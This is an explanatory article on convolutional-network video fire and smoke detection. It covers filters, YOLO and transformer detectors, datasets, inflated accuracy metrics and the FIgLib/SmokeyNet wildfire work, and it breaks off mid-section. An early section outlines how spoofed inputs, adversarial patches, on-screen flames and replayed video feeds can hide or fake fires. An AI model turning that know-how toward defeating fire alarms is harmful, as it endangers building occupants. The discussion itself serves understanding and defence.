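# Convolutional neural networks for video fire and smoke detection, and how false inputs can deceive them

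## What a camera fire alarm does and how it can be deceived

Video fire detection is the automatic search of camera pictures for flame or smoke. Cameras watch a forest, tunnel or warehouse, and software examines the pictures as they arrive and raises an alarm when part of one looks enough like a fire. Research began in the late 1990s, and for about the first fifteen years the software mostly followed hand-written rules about the colour and movement of flames. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters over an image and combine their responses into a prediction, have since taken over much of the field. Both kinds of software rely only on the picture, so someone who controls the picture, or the view in front of the lens, may be able to hide a real fire or cause a false alarm. An image or video that does this is called a spoofed input.

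### Why use a camera

A smoke detector on a ceiling can't raise an alarm until smoke reaches it, a wait that engineers call transport delay. In a tall atrium the delay can be long, and in a forest the smoke may never reach a detector at all. Heat detectors usually respond even later because they need a marked rise in temperature. A camera can detect a fire from a distance if it has a view of the smoke or flames. *Video fire detection* (Çetin, Dimitropoulos and colleagues, 2013), a survey from before CNNs took hold, puts the area that one steerable hilltop camera can cover at 100 km². In tests inside a University of Maryland field house, a commercial video system detected smoke plumes from 38 to 55 metres away, typically before the smoke had reached the ceiling, according to *Development of Video Image Detection Algorithm for Smoke Plumes*. The picture also shows where the fire is and which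 way the smoke is drifting, and a guard can check it without walking to the fire.

Camera fire alarms depend on line of sight and on light. *The development of test methods to assess video flame and video smoke detectors* (Chagger, 2019) describes trials by BRE, a British building-research organisation, in a hangar at night. Staff lit 15 test fires in front of a painted screen, 35 metres from the cameras, under dim artificial light of roughly 21 lux. Video smoke detectors from three manufacturers responded 92%, 62% and 21% of the time. The fires were deliberately difficult to detect, and some put white smoke against a white screen. Chagger does not name the products or say whether any of them used a CNN, so the figures do not measure the performance of CNNs in particular. Still, the results varied so much on the same fires that "video smoke detection" should not be treated as a single technology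 with a single reliability.

### From the scene to the alarm

When a camera films a thin column of smoke above a wooded ridge, light from the smoke and its surroundings passes through the lens to the sensor, which turns it into a grid of pixels, each with a number for red, green and blue, commonly from 0 to 255. These numbers depend partly on the camera, because every camera balances colour and brightness in its own way. When Chagger's team filmed the same burning foam with three cameras, the measured change in the picture rose and fell together in all three, but its size differed, and the team could not say exactly why.

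Distance also matters, because a more distant object spans fewer pixels. Çetin and colleagues use Johnson's criteria, a rule of thumb from infrared imaging that an object must span about 1.5 pixels for detection, 6 for recognition and 12 for identification. They apply the 12-pixel threshold to wildfire because a white smudge could just as well be dust behind a vehicle or fog above the trees.

The camera or a recorder then compresses the video, and a network usually carries it to a computer elsewhere. An uncompressed colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes about 50 megabits. Two BRE cameras with that frame size used about 535 and 42 kilobits per frame, and the smaller figure is less than a thousandth of the uncompressed size. Video encoders save space largely by discarding faint, fine detail, such as thin smoke.

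The CNN comes next. It may be a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image or tile, or an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a score. Muhammad, Ahmad and Lv (2019), in *Efficient deep CNN-based fire detection and localization in video surveillance applications*, built a classifier that takes 224 by 224 pixel images. Shrinking a full 1920-pixel-wide frame to that width reduces a plume 12 pixels across to 1.4 pixels, which is below even the limit for detection. This is one reason to cut large frames into tiles first.

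The CNN outputs a confidence score from 0 to 1, which must reach a set threshold to count as a detection. Lowering the threshold reduces missed fires but increases false alarms. Most systems also use temporal confirmation, which means they accept a detection only after it persists over several frames. This helps distinguish smoke, which lasts, from a glint off a windscreen, which is gone in a second. A camera delivers 25 to 30 frames per second, but Muhammad and colleagues think analysing one per second is enough because so little changes in between. The detectors in the BRE tests had adjustable sensitivity and delay, so two identical products can behave quite differently at different sites.

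A camera fire alarm sends its signal to a person or a fire alarm panel. Çetin and colleagues describe a system for forest lookout towers in which a guard checks each alarm on the screen. In 2013 they thought that no video system was fully reliable without a guard. In a building, the signal may go straight to the panel, which can sound the sirens before anyone has looked at the picture.

### What a convolution computes

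The filters in a CNN are small grids of numbers. Suppose a 3×3 patch of a grey image has three identical rows, each reading 10, 10, 200: dark on the left, bright on the right. Suppose the filter also has three identical rows, each reading −1, 0, 1. The computer multiplies each pixel by the filter number in the same position and adds up the nine products:

3 × [(−1 × 10) + (0 × 10) + (1 × 200)] = 3 × 190 = 570.

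This is a strong response to a vertical edge. The same filter gives 0 on a patch of uniform grey and a negative number on an edge that runs from bright to dark. If smoke drifts across the first patch and changes the pixel values in each row to 90, 90, 150, the response drops to 180. A convolution repeats this sum at every position in the image, and the resulting grid of responses is called a feature map.

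The filter itself is not new. Çetin and colleagues used the hand-picked row −1, 0, 1 to measure how fast brightness changes across a picture, and several early smoke detectors relied on the way smoke softens the edges behind it. In a CNN, training chooses the numbers in the filters, and there are a great many of them. The first layer of Muhammad and colleagues' network has 64 filters and so produces 64 feature maps.

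The network turns edges into a fire score in several steps. After each convolution, it typically sets negative responses to zero. Without such a step, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one larger convolution, so adding layers would bring no benefit. Pooling then shrinks the maps. In the network of Muhammad and colleagues, it keeps the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood and moves two pixels at a time, which roughly halves the width and height and makes the exact position of a plume matter less. Later layers apply new filters to the maps from earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges, then textures, then larger shapes. The last layer produces one number for each class, and the softmax function converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1. If the numbers are 3 for "fire" and 0 for "normal", the fire score is e³ / (e³ + e⁰), or about 0.95.

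Training sets the filter numbers, or weights. At the start they may be random, and the scores are worthless. For each labelled picture the computer calculates a loss, a measure of how wrong the score was. A common choice is −log *p*, where *p* is the score for the correct class: a fire picture with a fire score of 0.9 costs 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. Calculus gives the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step the other way:

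new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

After many thousands of such steps, the network separates the training pictures fairly well. Muhammad and colleagues used 10,319 pictures, about half of them with fire. They started with weights from a network that already recognised everyday objects, took small steps with a learning rate of 0.001, and went through the pictures ten times. Accuracy on the test data rose from 89.8% to 94.5%.

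The network learns whatever patterns distinguish training pictures with fire from those without it, and nobody gives it a definition of fire. These patterns may not be the ones a firefighter would name.

### The hand-written rules

Earlier designers defined fire with rules that are easy to read. *Automatic Fire Detection in Video Sequences* (Celik, Demirel and Ozkaramanli, 2006) describes a program that first models the fixed background and keeps only the pixels that have changed. A changed pixel counts as possible flame if it is redder than the average of the unchanged scene, its red value exceeds its green and its green exceeds its blue (R > G > B), and its colour falls within limits that the team derived from about 16 million fire pixels, marked by hand in 1,000 photographs. The program then groups neighbouring pixels into blobs and reports a fire if a blob's position and area change from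 frame to frame, because flames move constantly.

In *Fire Detection in Video Sequences Using a Generic Color Model*, Celik and Demirel (2009) moved the colour test to YCbCr, which codes brightness separately from hue, and reported a fire detection rate of up to 99%. Other groups tested for flicker. Turbulent flames flicker around 10 times a second (10 Hz), but Çetin and colleagues doubt that an uncontrolled fire has a single frequency and prefer to look for extra energy between 5 and 10 Hz.

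The weakness of this approach was false alarms, because falling autumn leaves, red cars and people in red clothes are also fire-coloured and move. A person walking in an orange jacket could meet every condition of the 2006 program. Each fix added another threshold that somebody had to tune for the site, and a value that worked in a tunnel might fail on a hillside.

The advantage of CNNs over earlier methods is harder to measure than usually suggested. Muhammad and colleagues compared methods on 31 videos, 14 with flames and 17 without. Celik's YCbCr colour rule missed no fires but had a false alarm rate of 29.41%, while the CNN missed 2.12% of fires and had a false alarm rate of 8.87%. But 29.41% is 5 out of 17, so the colour rule was scored on whole videos. No whole number of videos out of 17 gives 8.87%, so the CNN must have been scored on something smaller, presumably frames. Also, 15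 of the 17 videos labelled "normal" show smoke without visible flame, and an alarm on some of those would be useful in a forest. The best combination of hand-written rules in the same table classified 29 of the 31 videos correctly.

A second test, on 226 photographs that were not in the training set, is more persuasive. Muhammad and colleagues report an F-measure (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of 0.91 for the CNN and 0.54 for Celik's rule. The photographs include sunsets and fire-coloured lights, which are hard for a colour rule to distinguish from fire.

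### Two aims and three places to act

An attacker can try to stop the system from reporting a real fire (a suppression attack) or make it report a fire that does not exist (a triggering attack). A suppression attack has to work in every frame as the fire grows, and it does not affect a heat detector in the same room. A triggering attack has to succeed only once, for as long as the system requires a detection to last before it raises the alarm. The false alarm can empty a building or send a fire crew to the wrong place. If this happens often, staff may raise the threshold or stop believing the alarm, which would make a later fire easier to miss.

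Muhammad and colleagues changed a network's answer in both directions by editing one test picture. When they covered parts of the fire with background from the same image, the network labelled the result "normal" with a score of about 99%. When they then pasted in a small flame from another photograph, it labelled the picture "fire" with a score of about 78%. They call these tests attacks, though they did not optimise the changes, and a picture with its fire covered is arguably normal. But the example shows that an attacker can exploit the difference between what is in the picture and what is happening at the site, because the network scores only the picture.

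An attacker can deceive the alarm by altering pixels after the sensor records them and before the CNN receives them. The result is typically an adversarial example, an input changed, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. The attack uses the same mathematics as training, but it keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to find which pixel changes would raise or lower the score. This requires extensive access, because the attacker must be able to change the image inside the camera, the data network or the computer. Calculating the gradient directly also requires the model's internal parameters, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. A black-box attack works without them, for instance by submitting many pictures and observing the scores, or by preparing the changes on a similar model and hoping they also deceive the target.

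Far more people can change the scene in front of the camera than can log in to the system. Without a password, an attacker can place an obstruction, a fire-like light, artificial fog, a screen or an adversarial patch within view or in front of the lens. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern optimised to mislead a model. Any of these must still work after distance, weather, the lens and compression have degraded how it appears in the video.

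BRE's laboratory work suggests that a fire shown on a screen can set off some detectors. One maker's flame detector gave no alarm for a real gas flame behind an aperture, where the flame had no proper edges, yet responded to a looped recording of a flame on a laptop. Recorded smoke on a monitor also raised alarms, but did so consistently only after staff controlled the room light, the shadows and how long the detectors viewed the opening image. Chagger wanted a repeatable test rather than an attack, and does not say whether these detectors contained CNNs.

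The remaining place to attack is the video feed. An attacker who controls a camera, a recorder or the network between them can replay earlier footage that shows no fire, inject frames that the camera never took, or stop the video. This requires no knowledge of the CNN. A more accurate model is no defence, because the model may already be classifying the replayed footage correctly.

Fog, steam and low sun can cause the same errors without an attacker. *Early Fire and Smoke Detection Using Deep Learning*, a 2025 review from the University of Pisa and Mohammed Premier University, lists sunlight, headlights, fog and steam among the things that models still misclassify as fire. Researchers can collect images of such cases and train models on them. One dataset in the review *Video Fire Detection Methods Based on Deep Learning* has 18,413 real images sorted by whether they contain smoke, fog, both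 or neither, and another has a separate class for vehicle lights, streetlights and sunlight. Researchers can also use such datasets to estimate how often a detector fails in fog, and the estimate will hold as long as the fog on site resembles the fog in the images.

Such estimates do not cover an attacker, who can choose the conditions and keep trying until one of them works. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% on natural scenes may fail every time on a scene that an attacker selected to fool it. In practice, attacks can be hard to distinguish from natural errors, since an attacker can also wait for a foggy morning, and the alarm log for that morning may look no different from any other.

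## How a convolutional network finds fire or smoke in a single image

The first fire detectors to use CNNs were classifiers that gave one label to a whole picture. They can be small and fast, but they miss distant fires because they first shrink the picture to a few dozen or a few hundred pixels across. Classifying the picture tile by tile avoids this problem but takes more computation. Most recent systems use object detectors of the YOLO family, which process the whole picture in one pass and draw a box around each flame or plume.

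### One label for the whole picture

According to *Early Fire and Smoke Detection Using Deep Learning*, one of the earliest of these classifiers was a six-layer network that Frizzi and colleagues built in 2016 to recognise smoke and flames in surveillance video. In 2018 Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned GoogleNet, a much larger network for recognising everyday objects, by continuing its training on pictures of fire.

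*FireNet* (Jadon, Omama and colleagues, 2019) describes a small network designed from scratch because fine-tuned networks were too bulky for cheap hardware. It takes a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels and passes it through three convolution layers with 16, 32 and 64 filters. Pooling after each layer roughly halves the width and height, which leaves 64 feature maps of 6 by 6, or 2,304 numbers. Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, reduce these to 256 numbers, then 128, then 2. Softmax turns the last two into scores for fire and no fire. The network has 646,818 weights, about 91% of them in the first fully connected layer. It processes more than 24 pictures per second on a Raspberry Pi 3B, a cheap single-board computer.

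On frames from their own videos, Jadon and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.91%, with 1.95% false positives and 4.13% false negatives. These figures add up to about 100%, so the last two are shares of all test images. The reported recall (the share of fire images that the network detected) was 94%, which implies that the network missed about 6% of fire images and gave false alarms on about 6% of images without fire, roughly three times the reported 1.95%.

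FireNet detects only fire in its camera images. Jadon and colleagues added a physical sensor to detect smoke, because smoke is hard to distinguish from grey objects in an image, especially in the dark.

### Cutting the picture into tiles

A classifier can find smaller fires if the software cuts the picture into tiles and classifies each one at full resolution. *Nemo*, a 2022 benchmark for wildfire smoke detectors, gives the example of a 24-by-26-pixel plume in a 3072-by-2048-pixel image. The plume fills 0.0099% of the image but 1.2% of a 224-by-224-pixel tile. The tile's position also shows roughly where the smoke is.

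Covering that image takes 140 such tiles, 14 across and 10 down. Overlapping tiles work better, because otherwise a border may cut a plume in two, but overlap requires even more tiles. The *Nemo* team first rebuilt a tile-based wildfire detector by Govil and colleagues (2020) for comparison with their own work. They then switched to object detectors because the tile-based version was very slow and how accurately it located smoke depended heavily on the size and number of tiles.

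Dividing an image into tiles also gives more chances for a false alarm. If each of the 140 tiles had a false alarm rate of 0.1% and their errors were independent, the rate for the whole image would be 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰, or about 13%. The errors are not independent, because neighbouring tiles often show the same cloud, but a tile classifier still needs a much lower false alarm rate per tile than a whole-image classifier needs per image. Some detectors still use tiles, including the wildfire detector SmokeyNet.

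### How a YOLO detector works

Redmon and colleagues introduced the first version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once") in 2015. Older detectors such as Faster R-CNN work in two stages, first proposing regions that may contain an object and then refining each region. For smoke, the refinement helps little and can even do harm, because a plume has no exact outline. For this reason, *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from YOLOX, a one-stage member of the YOLO family.

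YOLOX first passes the picture through a backbone, a stack of convolutions that shrinks it. For a picture of 640 by 640 pixels, the detector keeps feature maps at three scales, with 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 positions. The 80 by 80 map preserves the location of small objects, while the coarser maps summarise larger areas, which helps to distinguish a grey smudge above a forest from one above a chimney. Connecting layers, called the neck, then merge the maps so that each contains both detail and context.

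The remaining part, the head, makes a prediction at each of the 8,400 positions (6,400 + 1,600 + 400). Each prediction consists of four numbers for the location and size of a box, a confidence score for whether the box contains any object, and a score for each class. If the confidence score is 0.9 and the smoke score is 0.8, the final score for smoke is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Newer versions such as YOLO11 have no separate confidence score and use the class score alone.

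Training requires a measure of how well a predicted box fits the box that a person drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area of overlap / (area of box A + area of box B − area of overlap).

Suppose both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 30 high, and the predicted one lies 10 pixels too far to the right. Each has an area of 1,200 pixels, the overlap is 30 × 30 = 900, and the IoU is 900 / (1,200 + 1,200 − 900) = 0.6. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

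The training loss adds up the errors in the box, the confidence score and the class. In a simple version the box loss is 1 − IoU, and the other two use the logarithm from ordinary classifier training. If a position in the middle of a plume has an IoU of 0.6, a confidence score of 0.6 and a smoke score of 0.8, then

loss = (1 − 0.6) − log 0.6 − log 0.8 = 0.40 + 0.51 + 0.22 = 1.13.

Actual versions give the terms different weights, and YOLO11 replaces the confidence term with one for the exact placement of the box edges. At a position without smoke, YOLOX counts only the confidence term. But there are many such positions, because YOLOX treats only the 3 by 3 positions at the centre of a labelled box as smoke. If each of the roughly 8,390 others adds 0.01 to the loss, together they add about 84, while the nine smoke positions in this example add about 10. The choice of background positions therefore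 strongly affects what the network learns.

After training, neighbouring positions often predict nearly the same box, so non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. If two boxes with scores of 0.80 and 0.65 have an IoU of 0.6, a limit of 0.5 deletes the lower-scoring box and a limit of 0.7 keeps both. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) used the default limits of 0.7 for YOLOv8n and 0.6 for YOLOv5s. The choice of limit makes little difference to a simple alarm, because the box with the highest score always survives.

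If any single box can raise the alarm, hiding a fire is harder than faking one. A suppression attack has to push the score of every box around the fire below the alarm threshold, while a triggering attack needs only one high-scoring box anywhere in the image.

### How researchers score the boxes

Researchers usually count a predicted box as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled box. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Average precision (AP) combines the two across all choices of minimum confidence score.

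Suppose the test pictures contain two plumes and the detector predicts three boxes. In order of score, the first is correct, the second is wrong and the third is correct. The detector finds the first plume at a precision of 1 and the second at a precision of 2/3, so the AP is about (1 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP over all classes. For mAP@50, a correct box must have an IoU of at least 0.5. mAP@50–95 is the average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so tightly fitting boxes score higher.

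A fire alarm does not need tightly fitting boxes. Sandireddy tested two small detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, and measured an mAP@50 of only 0.746 and 0.771. But when he scored each image by its highest box score, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.993 and 0.995. AUC is the probability that a random image with fire or smoke scores higher than a random image without either, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A misplaced box, or a missed second flame in the same image, lowers the mAP but does not affect the alarm.

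### Faint smoke and small plumes

Smoke is translucent, so its colour in an image mixes with the colour of the background. If smoke with a brightness of 200 blocks a tenth of the light from a background of brightness *b*, the pixel value is roughly 0.9*b* + 0.1 × 200. Dark trees with a value of 80 become 92, a small but measurable change, while a pale sky with a value of 210 becomes 209. The same plume may therefore be visible against a dark hillside but not against the sky above it.

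Smoke also has no fixed shape and thins out gradually, so two careful people may draw quite different boxes around it. If one person boxes only the dense base, 20 by 20 pixels, and the detector boxes the whole visible plume, 40 by 40 pixels, the IoU is 400 / 1,600 = 0.25. The standard test counts this as an error, although the detector has found the smoke. Wang and colleagues therefore require an IoU of only 0.1.

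Unclear edges also disrupt training. A labelled plume could usually be boxed in other reasonable ways, but ordinary training treats those other boxes as background. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by taking only a small random sample of background positions from pictures with smoke. They took most of their background examples from pictures without smoke, choosing the positions where the detector gave the highest false scores. The image AUC rose from 0.765 to 0.900 while the AP for boxes fell from 0.537 to 0.503, which is a good trade-off for a fire alarm.

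A wildfire plume often begins as a few pixels, and resizing makes it smaller. Many YOLO detectors shrink the longer side of the image to 640 pixels. This reduces an image 3,072 pixels wide by a factor of 4.8, so the 24 by 26 pixel plume from *Nemo* ends up at about 5 by 5.4 pixels. That is below the 6 pixels that Johnson's criteria set for recognition, and smaller than the 8 by 8 pixels covered by one position on the 80 by 80 feature map. Resizing also reduces the contrast of fine detail by averaging it with its surroundings. A wisp 2 pixels wide and 12 brightness levels above its background ends up only about 5 levels above it.

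Small boxes are also harder to place accurately enough to count as correct. If a 50 by 50 pixel box is 2 pixels off to one side, its IoU is 0.92, but a 5 by 5 pixel box with the same error has an IoU of 0.43 and fails the test.

Larger input images help a detector find somewhat more fires. In *Scalable Automated Video Labeling for Early Wildfire Smoke Detection*, Nagaraja, Zhao and Bartos trained the same detector with input widths of 480, 640 and 960 pixels and tested it on 144 wildfire sequences not used in training. At those widths it detected 106, 111 and 116 of the fires. Doubling the width quadruples the number of pixels, so detecting the ten extra fires took about four times as much computing. The mAP@50 on the ordinary test images barely changed, at 0.966, 0.971 and 0.967, so it did not reflect the improvement.

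### What the datasets contain and leave out

D-Fire is a common benchmark for fire and smoke detection. De Venâncio, Lisboa and Barbosa released it in 2022 with 21,527 images in four categories: fire only, smoke only, both, and neither. Smoke appears alone in 5,867 images and with fire in 4,658. Many images in the "neither" category show scenes that people or software might mistake for fire. The standard split has 17,221 training images and 4,306 test images.

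Some D-Fire labels are debatable. Sandireddy found an image in which a white plume from a power plant's cooling towers was labelled "smoke". A detector that ignores the plume is scored as missing smoke, although it is arguably right. Some false alarms were small spots near the horizon in pictures from hillside cameras, and he could not tell whether they were unlabelled distant smoke.

The SKLFS-WildFire dataset comes from the State Key Laboratory of Fire Science in Hefei, China, and contains only pictures from working forest cameras. Wang and colleagues used 299,827 images for training and 50,735 for testing. They put training and test cameras in separate administrative regions, so a detector can't score well by memorising a particular ridge. Most of the pictures without smoke are difficult because they triggered false alarms in earlier detectors, including Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5. The training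 images are not public, for privacy reasons, and the dataset has no indoor scenes or infrared pictures.

General-purpose detectors did much worse on this test than YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s did on D-Fire. After training on the SKLFS-WildFire images, YOLOv3 reached an image AUC of 0.588, barely better than chance, and the small version of YOLOX reached 0.679. Sandireddy tested different models, and a test set made from the mistakes of older detectors is bound to be hard for similar ones. Even so, an AUC of 0.99 on D-Fire does not guarantee that a detector will work in unfamiliar terrain.

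*Early Fire and Smoke Detection Using Deep Learning* also notes that most public datasets have fewer than 10,000 samples and lack night-time, urban or foggy scenes. The effect is visible in the results of Nagaraja and colleagues. Their training data included some night-time smoke, but of about 30 held-out fires that one of their models missed, 14 began at night.

#### How accuracy becomes inflated

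Neighbouring video frames are often nearly identical. If researchers divide the frames at random, one frame may go into the training set and its neighbour into the test set. The network can then classify the test frame correctly because it was trained on almost the same picture. Researchers should therefore assign each whole video, or better still all the footage from a site, to either the training set or the test set.

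FireNet shows how easily training and test data can overlap. Jadon and colleagues reported that the network was more accurate on an older set of 31 videos (96.53%) than on their own test images, and they attribute this to the older set's limited variety. But they had also taken some of their training images from the same 31 videos, which may partly explain the higher figure.

D-Fire may have a milder form of the problem. Sandireddy reports that Feng and colleagues searched it for exact duplicates and found none, but did not search for near-duplicates. He noticed one near-duplicate pair among the test images that YOLOv8n missed. These findings don't establish how many near-duplicate pairs are split between the training and test sets.

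Easy pictures without fire also inflate accuracy. Suppose a detector is tested on 900 pictures of clear sky and 100 of fog, and it raises false alarms on 30 of the fog pictures and none of the others. Its false alarm rate is 3% overall but 30% in fog. Accuracy can mislead even when the pictures are hard. Only about 7% of the SKLFS-WildFire test images contain smoke, so a program that never raised an alarm would be about 93% accurate.

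### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on small YOLO models for cheap devices and on larger training sets for wildfire smoke. HIFE-YOLO (Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a lightweight detector based on YOLO11n and trained on D-Fire. Besides the usual box scores, Feng and colleagues report the share of images without labelled fire or smoke that receive at least one box with a score of 0.25 or more. Using the same measure, Sandireddy reports 3.24% for the unmodified YOLO11n, 2.4% for YOLOv8n and 2.9% for YOLOv5s. A false alarm rate of around 3% per image would be too high for a camera that checks one image every second, so these detectors need further checks before they alert anyone.

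Nagaraja and colleagues addressed the shortage of labelled smoke images. They first trained YOLO11 on two existing datasets, D-Fire and the French Pyro-SDIS, and ran it on videos from Californian wildfire cameras. Where it found smoke, SAM2, a general model for outlining objects in video, traced the plume through neighbouring frames. The software then drew the smallest rectangle around each outline, and people reviewed the videos to remove clouds labelled as smoke. The team played some of the footage backwards so that SAM2 could start from an obvious plume and follow it back to its faint beginning. This often labelled smoke two or three minutes earlier than YOLO11 alone. The combined dataset has 170,573 frames, 72% of which contain smoke.

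One proposal uses two detectors trained on this dataset in sequence. RT-DETR, which misses fewer plumes, gives the early warning, and YOLO11 then confirms it.

| Detector | Test images | mAP@50 | mAP@50–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (Sandireddy) | D-Fire | 0.746 | 0.424 |
| YOLOv5s (Sandireddy) | D-Fire | 0.771 | 0.429 |
| YOLO11x before the new labels (Nagaraja and colleagues) | D-Fire and Pyro-SDIS | 0.855 | 0.545 |
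| YOLO11x with the new labels (Nagaraja and colleagues) | Mixture of four datasets | 0.967 | 0.880 |
| RT-DETR-l with the new labels (Nagaraja and colleagues) | Mixture of four datasets | 0.971 | 0.856 |

The increase from 0.545 to 0.880 can't be attributed to the new training images alone, because the test images changed too. The new test set is a random 5% of the combined dataset, in which about 70% of the frames come from the automatically labelled videos. It therefore probably contains near-duplicates of training images, and a high score partly reflects how well the detector reproduces boxes drawn by another YOLO model and SAM2.

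Results were more modest on the 144 held-out fires. Without the new labels, YOLO11x detected 104 of them and had false detections in 18 sequences. With the new labels, it detected 110, about 76%, and had false detections in 4 sequences. RT-DETR detected 111 fires. Nagaraja and colleagues tested the two models separately, but if an alert needs both, the pair can detect at most 110. Their abstract mentions no false positives on these sequences, which does not match the four in the results.

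Smoke gets a lower box score than fire in some tests and a higher one in others. *Attention-Based Spatio-Temporal Approach for Fire and Smoke Detection* (2026) reports 0.92 for fire and 0.75 for smoke with YOLOv5m6, which uses images of 1280 by 1280 pixels and takes 20 milliseconds to process each one. On D-Fire, YOLOv8n does better on smoke, with an AP of 0.807 compared with 0.684 for fire. But Sandireddy found that, among whole images, both of his detectors most often missed those with only smoke, which matters because smoke is often the first sign of a fire.

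Developers quickly adopt new YOLO versions for fire detection. An Intel software package, *Fire and Smoke Detection*, already uses a community-trained YOLO26 model. The package displays a banner that reports fire or smoke, but it does not draw bounding boxes.

### Convolutions and transformers

A transformer divides the picture into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence the others. These attention weights depend on the picture and can connect distant areas in a single step. A convolution combines only neighbouring pixels, so a CNN needs many layers to connect the two sides of a picture. Many detectors use both, including DETR and the faster RT-DETR, which extract features with a CNN and then process them with a transformer. They predict a fixed number of boxes, and training matches each labelled object to just one box, so they need no non-maximum suppression.

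Wang and colleagues compared backbones inside the same YOLOX detector on SKLFS-WildFire:

| Backbone | Box AP, IoU ≥ 0.1 | Image AUC | Weights (millions) | Operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPDarknet Small (CNN) | 0.504 | 0.679 | 8.9 | 26.6 |
| CSPDarknet Large (CNN) | 0.506 | 0.712 | 54.2 | 155.7 |
| Swin Tiny (transformer) | 0.476 | 0.732 | 35.8 | 50.5 |
| Swin Tiny with contrast module | 0.537 | 0.765 | 35.9 | 53.3 |

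The plain transformer ranked whole images slightly better than the large CNN, with a third of the operations, but it placed boxes less accurately. Wang and colleagues think that transformers capture context well but lose fine differences in colour, texture and transparency. To address this, their contrast module shifts a feature map sideways by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 positions, subtracts each shifted copy from the original, and repeats the process vertically. This resembles the edge filter −1, 0, 1 with wider gaps, and it responds to a plume that fades gradually. The module improved both image ranking and box placement with almost no extra computation. Changing how background positions were sampled helped far more, raising the image AUC by 0.135, compared with 0.020 from replacing the large CNN with the plain transformer.

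*Nemo* reports a much larger advantage for transformers. DETR detected 97.9% of 95 early-stage wildfires, while two older CNN detectors, Faster R-CNN (2015) and RetinaNet (2017), detected 68.4% and 54.7%. Compared with YOLO11, a newer CNN, the transformer in the study by Nagaraja and colleagues detected just one more fire out of 144. It detected fires about four minutes earlier on average but made more false detections. The evidence does not show that either design is better in general, and the choice of training pictures seems to matter at least as much.

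### Natural look-alikes

In Sandireddy's test, the pictures that most strongly misled YOLOv8n included a foggy forest, mountains under cloud and a bedroom lamp with a warm glow. YOLOv5s also reacted to street lights and decorative lights. *Improving Fire and Smoke Detection with You Only Look Once 11* describes a 2025 detector that confused distant smoke with clouds, scattered light with smoke, and red sunset clouds with fire. Wang and colleagues add hazy air and the blur from a moving or zooming camera, which soften a picture much as thin smoke does.

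Clouds are a particular problem for hillside cameras. In the sequences that Nagaraja and colleagues examined, total cloud cover had a correlation of 0.46 with false detections by RT-DETR and 0.22 with those by YOLO11. They did not separate the effect of cloud from that of season or time of day, so these figures are only a rough guide. Training can make the problem worse. Engineers often change the colours of training pictures at random to add variety, and Nagaraja and colleagues warn that this can make a cloud look like smoke.

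To reduce such errors, the *Nemo* team trained its models with collages of scenes with and without smoke, and all the models gave considerably fewer false alarms. This training works only if the images contain enough information to distinguish smoke from its look-alikes, which some do not. Wang and colleagues note that even people struggle to recognise the smoke in a single frame from FIgLib, a library of wildfire sequences.

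## How detectors use several frames

Some detectors feed several frames into one neural network, which can learn how smoke and flames change over time. Others analyse each frame separately and raise an alarm only if a detection persists. SmokeyNet, a network for detecting wildfire smoke, takes in two frames, but the second adds only about one percentage point to its accuracy. Waiting for a detection to persist can remove far more false alarms than adding a second frame, but it can also make a fire easier to hide from the detector.

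### What movement reveals

Smoke from a new fire grows and drifts, and flames flicker, while a lamp or a white wall stays the same. The simplest way to detect these changes is to subtract one frame from the next. In the earlier example, thin smoke raised the brightness of dark trees from 80 to 92. Subtracting the smoke-free frame leaves 12 where the smoke is and about 0 wherever nothing has changed, including at a lamp that a single-frame detector mistakes for fire. However, clouds, fog and headlights also move, and a camera that sways in the wind shifts the whole image.

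The frame rate limits which movements a detector can use. A detector needs more than 20 frames per second to measure a flicker of 10 cycles per second, so it can do this with ordinary video but not if it checks only one frame per second. Many wildfire cameras supply only one image a minute, and in that time a wind of 5 metres per second carries smoke 300 metres. Two consecutive images can therefore show that a plume has grown, but not how it moved in between.

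### The FIgLib library

The Fire Ignition Library (FIgLib) is a public collection of wildfire images from fixed cameras on mountaintops in Southern California. *FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (Dewangan, Pande and colleagues, 2021) describes 315 fires recorded by 101 cameras between June 2016 and July 2021. A typical sequence has 81 images, taken about a minute apart from 40 minutes before the fire starts to 40 minutes after. The library had 24,800 images at the time. Nagaraja and colleagues report that it now holds more than 400 sequences.

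Each sequence shows the same hillside with and without smoke, so a network can't succeed by recognising the hillside. A network could do so with some earlier collections, because each video showed smoke either throughout or not at all.

Dewangan and colleagues removed 45 fires, including 19 at night and 16 in which the smoke was doubtful. They used 144 of the remaining fires for training, 64 for choosing settings and 62 for testing, and kept all images of a fire in the same group. Govil and colleagues, who built the earlier tile-based detector, had not done this, so some of their 250 test images came from the same fires as their training images, only ten minutes apart. They reported 91% accuracy, but when they ran the detector on 65 cameras for nine days, only 21% of its notifications showed smoke from a real fire.

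### How SmokeyNet works

SmokeyNet first shrinks each image to 1,856 by 1,392 pixels and cuts off the top 352 rows, which are mostly sky, to avoid false alarms from clouds. It then divides the rest into 45 tiles, nine across and five down. Each tile is 224 by 224 pixels and overlaps its neighbors by 20 pixels. It does the same with the previous image from the camera, taken about a minute earlier.

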